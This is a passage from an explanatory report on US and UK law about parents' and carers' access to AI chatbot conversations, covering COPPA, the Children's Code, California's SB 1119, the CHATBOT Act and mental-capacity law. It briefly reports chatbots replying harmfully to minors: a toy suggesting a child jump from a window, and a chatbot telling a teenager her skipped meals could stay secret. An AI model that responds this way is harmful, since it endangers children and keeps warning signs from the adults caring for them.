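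American parents of children under 13 have the clearest legal right to see what a child told an AI. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) and the federal rule that implements it, a company must get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child. If the parent asks, the company must provide "a means of reviewing any personal information collected from the child", according to eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the US government's online edition of the regulation. The parent can also stop further collection and have the information deleted.

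A child's remarks count as personal information if the company combines them with an identifier, such as a customer number or a device's serial number. Sam's sentence about Rosie would therefore count if the toy company stored it under his account. Miko says the text it stores contains no personal data. But if it can find a child's text to delete it when the account closes, the text is presumably linked to an identifier, and parents would have a good argument that they may review it.

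The company did not collect the toy's replies from the child. Read literally, COPPA therefore entitles Sam's parents to see what he said but not what the toy said, even when it suggests jumping from a window. His parents need to see the toy's replies more than his own words. A company may show them both, as Bondu does. A parent could also argue that a reply repeating Sam's words contains information collected from him, but no court appears to have decided the point.

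COPPA does not require a company to keep a log, either. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the COPPA rule, amended it in 2025, partly to "give parents control over their children's personal information". Companies may now keep a child's information "for only as long as is reasonably necessary" for the purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. The rule sets no number of days, but companies must publish a written policy with a timeframe for deletion. Bondu keeps text for 12 months after an account closes, which is lawful only if the company can name a purpose that still requires it. That is difficult once the child has stopped using the toy.

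The parent's right has no exception for a dangerous parent. A company must check that the person asking is the child's parent or legal guardian, and if it follows reasonable procedures in good faith, it is not liable for what it discloses. The rule's section on parental review does not require the company to tell the child about the disclosure. COPPA applies only to services directed at children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13, so a 10-year-old who registers with a general chatbot as a 15-year-old falls outside it until the company learns the child's real age.

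### The British rule against hidden monitoring

The UK's Children's Code applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including connected toys. It does not entitle parents to see anything. If a service lets parents monitor a child, it should give the child "a clear and obvious sign", such as a lit-up icon, whenever monitoring is active, according to *11. Parental controls*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The service should also explain the monitoring in words the child can understand.

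The regulator and the courts take the code into account when they apply data protection law, though it is not a statute. ICO's *Parental controls*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, warns that a service risks breaking the legal requirement of fairness and transparency if children don't know about the controls. The regulator also expects services to remove the controls automatically when the child turns 18 and to tell both the child and the parent. ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children's code* adds that services should tell parents about the child's right to privacy. This guidance is close to the UN children's committee's view that monitoring should be proportionate and normally done openly.

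A British company therefore takes a legal risk if it offers parents a secret reading mode. The code governs companies, not parents, so it doesn't apply to a mother who picks up her daughter's phone at night. It is also unclear how the sign should work for a system like ChatGPT's, which scans every conversation but rarely alerts anyone. Lena would learn much more from an icon that appeared only when an alert went out than from one that was always on, which would soon mean nothing to her.

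British and EU data protection law also gives people a right to a copy of their own data, and this right belongs to the child, even a very young one. Under the ICO's guidance, a company should consider whether the child is mature enough to understand the right. If so, it should normally deal with the child; otherwise, a parent can usually make the request if that serves the child's interests. In Scotland, the law presumes that a child of 12 is mature enough. The copy should include information relating to the child, whoever wrote it, so it would probably cover many of the chatbot's replies. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses, lists prominent tools for getting and deleting data among the code's requirements, so Lena should be able to download her own conversations and decide whether to show them to anyone.

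### What the American chatbot laws require

By late August 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). The table covers the bills that deal most directly with what parents see.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Operative words | What a parent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" | Nothing |
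| California SB 1119 | Signed, with its main duties starting in July 2027 | "a notification to the parent as soon as practicable" | In some cases, an alert |
| Laws in Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado | Signed | Tools to "manage the account holder's privacy and account settings" | Control of settings |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | Approved by a Senate committee | "a full record of the conversations and activity" | The full transcript |

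None of these requires a summary or a topic report. Character.AI's weekly email and Meta's list of topics are the companies' own inventions.

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. It requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. According to *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis for California's legislators, SB 243 also requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them. These protections all work within the conversation, and companies don't have to tell any adult at home about it.

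SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, was signed on 10 September 2026. When a chatbot company finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line, or do both (the text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). A company could therefore comply by adding a helpline button, without contacting a parent before a child is hurt. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that a company "will be required to alert parents" if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but under the law as passed, alerting a parent is only one of the two options.

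An earlier draft was stricter. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, an analysis of that draft, it required notifying a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, even if the risk was not self-harm. The final text has no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable". OpenAI's own promise to notify parents within an hour is more demanding.

If a company chooses to alert a parent, the law protects the child in ways that ChatGPT's published procedure does not. The company must tell the child that it is notifying the parent, and must not send the notice if that risks seriously harming the child. The second requirement could protect the girl with the violent father in Common Sense Media's test, but only if the company knows or believes what she wrote about him. The company must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may hear about signs of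 danger.

If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. In that case, and whenever it has given notice of an imminent threat, it must also keep the conversations that indicate self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. A family in the Raines' position could then count on the evidence still existing, but the record could also be stolen during that time.

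The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hide that they use it, or from discouraging a child from raising a health concern with an appropriate adult. Legislators seem to have wanted to prevent replies like the one Lena got, in which the chatbot said her skipped lunches could stay between the two of them. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change these limits.

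SB 1119 deletes SB 243's separate duties towards users whom a company knows to be minors, as the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) confirms. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it appears to take effect in January 2027, leaving a six-month gap before the replacement duties begin.

The other six states in the table do not require companies to let parents see the content of conversations. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026) explains that Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa will require tools for the parents of children under 13, and for the parents of older minors when the risks warrant them. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will require them for everyone under 18. A company could probably satisfy these laws with controls like ChatGPT's, which let Lena's mother set quiet hours but not read Lena's conversations.

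The CHATBOT Act would go much further. Senators including Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. It would require a "family account" for every chatbot user under 13. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the parent could choose to make it a family account. The *CHATBOT Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let the parent of a child or teenager with a family account open the full record and use features to "monitor, analyze, and understand" it "at scale". Jonah's father, for example, could ask the software to search his son's chats for the word "gay". The section that creates this access does not require anyone to tell the teenager, and makes no exception for a parent who is a threat.

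The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*), but the bill doesn't appear to have become law by December 2026. The House had already passed its own child-safety package in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators called that package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

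Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects that the bill imposes a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI. That is a fair criticism of compulsory consent, but on transcripts, the bill lets parents of teenagers decline a family account. The weakness there is that the parent alone decides, so a 17-year-old would have no more say than a 5-year-old.

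### When an adult can refuse

No equivalent of COPPA applies to Ruth. In England and Wales, relatives have no automatic right to make decisions for an adult or read that adult's papers, and next of kin have no special status. The main statute is the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies from the age of 16.

The act presumes that Walter can decide for himself. Someone who thinks otherwise has to show that an impairment of his mind or brain makes him unable to do at least one of four things: understand the information relevant to this decision, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. Before Ruth concludes that he can't decide, she must give him all practicable help, and she can't treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity.

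The information relevant to whether Ruth may read Walter's conversations is fairly simple. He needs to understand that the assistant keeps what he says, that Ruth would see it, and that this includes what he has said about her. She could show him a page of the conversations at ten in the morning and ask what he thinks. If he understands and says no, she must not read them, even if he forgets the discussion by lunchtime.

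If he can't decide, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests. Under the act, they must consider his values and his past and present wishes, especially anything he wrote down while he had capacity. They should consult people who care for him and involve him as far as possible. They must also consider whether something less restrictive would work as well, such as counting his pills instead of opening the log.

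The act protects people from liability when they do something "in connection with" the care of a person who lacks capacity, provided they have reasonable grounds for their view of that person's capacity and interests. Helping Walter wash is clearly care. Reading last night's question about his tablets probably is too, but reading a year of chats about his marriage would be hard to defend as care. Even where the protection applies, it does not oblige a company to send Ruth anything.

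### Whether anyone may decide for him

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges the idea of deciding for Walter. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Article 22 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and communications, wherever they live.

The committee that monitors the convention concluded in its first general comment (2014) that countries must abolish substitute decision-making, in which one person decides for another based on that person's best interests, and support people in making their own decisions instead. If nobody can establish what a person wants after real efforts to find out, the supporter should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Canada and Australia declared when they ratified the convention that they understood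 it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. Britain has ratified it but kept the best-interests test. The United States signed it but has not ratified it.

The two tests can lead to different decisions about a log. Suppose Walter can no longer decide for himself, always kept his letters private, and has started asking the assistant how to pay strangers. Under the best-interests test, Ruth could weigh his love of privacy against the danger and decide to read the messages about money. Under the committee's approach, she would ask what Walter would want if he understood the situation. She might still conclude that he would rather share a few messages than lose his savings, but she could not read them just because doing so would be good for him.

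The dispute matters less for how she should go about it. Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. It also requires measures to be proportionate, as brief as possible and regularly reviewed, so on any reading of the article, Martin should not have an open-ended login.

### In a care home

US federal regulations require nursing homes that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, to respect residents' privacy in their "electronic communications" and in their use of email, video calls and the internet. A resident's representative can exercise these rights only as far as the resident or a court has allowed, and must consider the resident's wishes. The regulations do not cover assisted living homes.

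It is uncertain whether this covers a chat with an AI. The regulations were written with letters, phone calls and emails in mind, which all involve another person. A home would struggle to argue that it may read the health questions a resident types into a chatbot on her own tablet. The law is less clear when the home supplies a companion robot and receives its reports on her mood as part of her care.

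State laws on cameras in residents' rooms are the closest model for settling such questions. Several states, including Texas, Illinois and Minnesota, let residents or their families install a camera under set conditions, usually including the consent of any roommate. In Minnesota, a relative who wants to consent for a resident must first ask her whether she wants the camera, and explain who may see the recordings and that she can refuse all recording. The relative may consent only if she doesn't object and a medical professional has determined that she cannot understand what monitoring would mean. Illinois has similar protection for residents who object.

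Helen nodded and then forgot. These laws would probably still allow the camera in her room, because a nod doesn't count as an objection. They would protect her only if someone noticed her pulling her cardigan closed and treated it as a refusal. Some of the laws also cover devices that record sound, so a voice assistant that stores audio might need the same consent from Helen and the woman in the next bed. But the laws were aimed at surveillance equipment, and their application to an assistant is untested.

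### Powers of attorney and guardianship orders

A person who still has mental capacity can use a power of attorney to choose someone to act for them. A court makes a guardianship order, usually after the person has lost that capacity. Probably few of these documents were written with chatbots in mind.

Most American states have adopted a uniform law on fiduciaries' access to digital assets, which distinguishes the content of electronic communications from a catalogue of who communicated with whom and when. An agent with general authority under a power of attorney can get the catalogue, but can get the content only if the document expressly grants it. A conservator, the person a court appoints to manage someone's property, also gets no content by default. If the company offers an online tool for naming who may see an account, a choice made there overrides the power of attorney.

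It is unclear whether a chat with an AI counts as a communication under this law. If it does, Walter's chats have strong protection. If it is only a stored file, an agent with general authority could get all of it, and what Walter confided to a chatbot would be less private than even his routine emails.

England has two kinds of lasting power of attorney, one for property and financial affairs and one for health and welfare. An attorney can use the health and welfare kind only once the person lacks capacity for the decision in question. Neither standard form mentions AI conversations, which can mix money, illness and grief in one file. In its guidance on access requests, the ICO accepts that no specific provision lets an attorney request someone's data, but considers it reasonable to assume that a property attorney or a court-appointed deputy has the authority to do so. An attorney who handles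 a man's bank account might therefore obtain what he told an AI about his bladder. A better power of attorney would specify what the attorney may see, for example his questions about medicine and payments but nothing about his late wife.

If Ruth reads Walter's history with the password he gave her for repairs, she may exceed her permission under laws against unauthorised computer access. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a worried daughter, but the log might become evidence in a dispute with Martin, who would certainly raise it.

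### The same request from three families

In this example, Sam is 10, Lena is 16, Walter has moderate dementia, and today's law still applies. All three use a chatbot that stores their ages and conversation history. Each family asks the company for every message their relative and the chatbot exchanged in November. Nothing in the conversations suggests an emergency.

| Whose conversations | In the United States | In England |
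|---|---|---|
| Sam, 10 | The company must let his parent review what he wrote, and may add the replies | The company may answer his parent if he is too young to understand the right and disclosure serves his interests |
| Lena, 16 | COPPA gives her mother no right, but California's consumer privacy law might | The company should normally answer only Lena, or her mother with Lena's agreement |
| Walter, moderate dementia | Ruth needs his consent or legal authority, which in most states must expressly cover content | Ruth needs his permission if he can give it, and otherwise authority from a power of attorney or the court |

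Lena's case is the most unsettled. California's consumer privacy law lets people request the data a business holds on them, and lets parents do so on behalf of a "minor child", which in California means anyone under 18. SB 1119 expressly leaves this right intact. If a court applied it to a 16-year-old's chats against her wishes, OpenAI might have to hand over the transcripts that its parental controls withhold. Jonah's father could make the same kind of request. A company could reply that a request Lena opposes is not made on her behalf. That seems the better reading, but no court or regulator has yet adopted it.

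Sam's mother has the clearer right in America but may receive more in England, where the copy could well include the chatbot's replies.

In either country, Ruth should ask Walter first. If he understands the request on a good morning, he can agree to part of it and download the pages himself. If he can't, and he has never signed a power of attorney, she would have to apply to a court. In England, the Court of Protection can make a single decision about the log, and under the Mental Capacity Act it should prefer that to giving a deputy lasting powers. An application would take far too long for a question about a white pill, but a pharmacist could check Walter's tablets the same afternoon.
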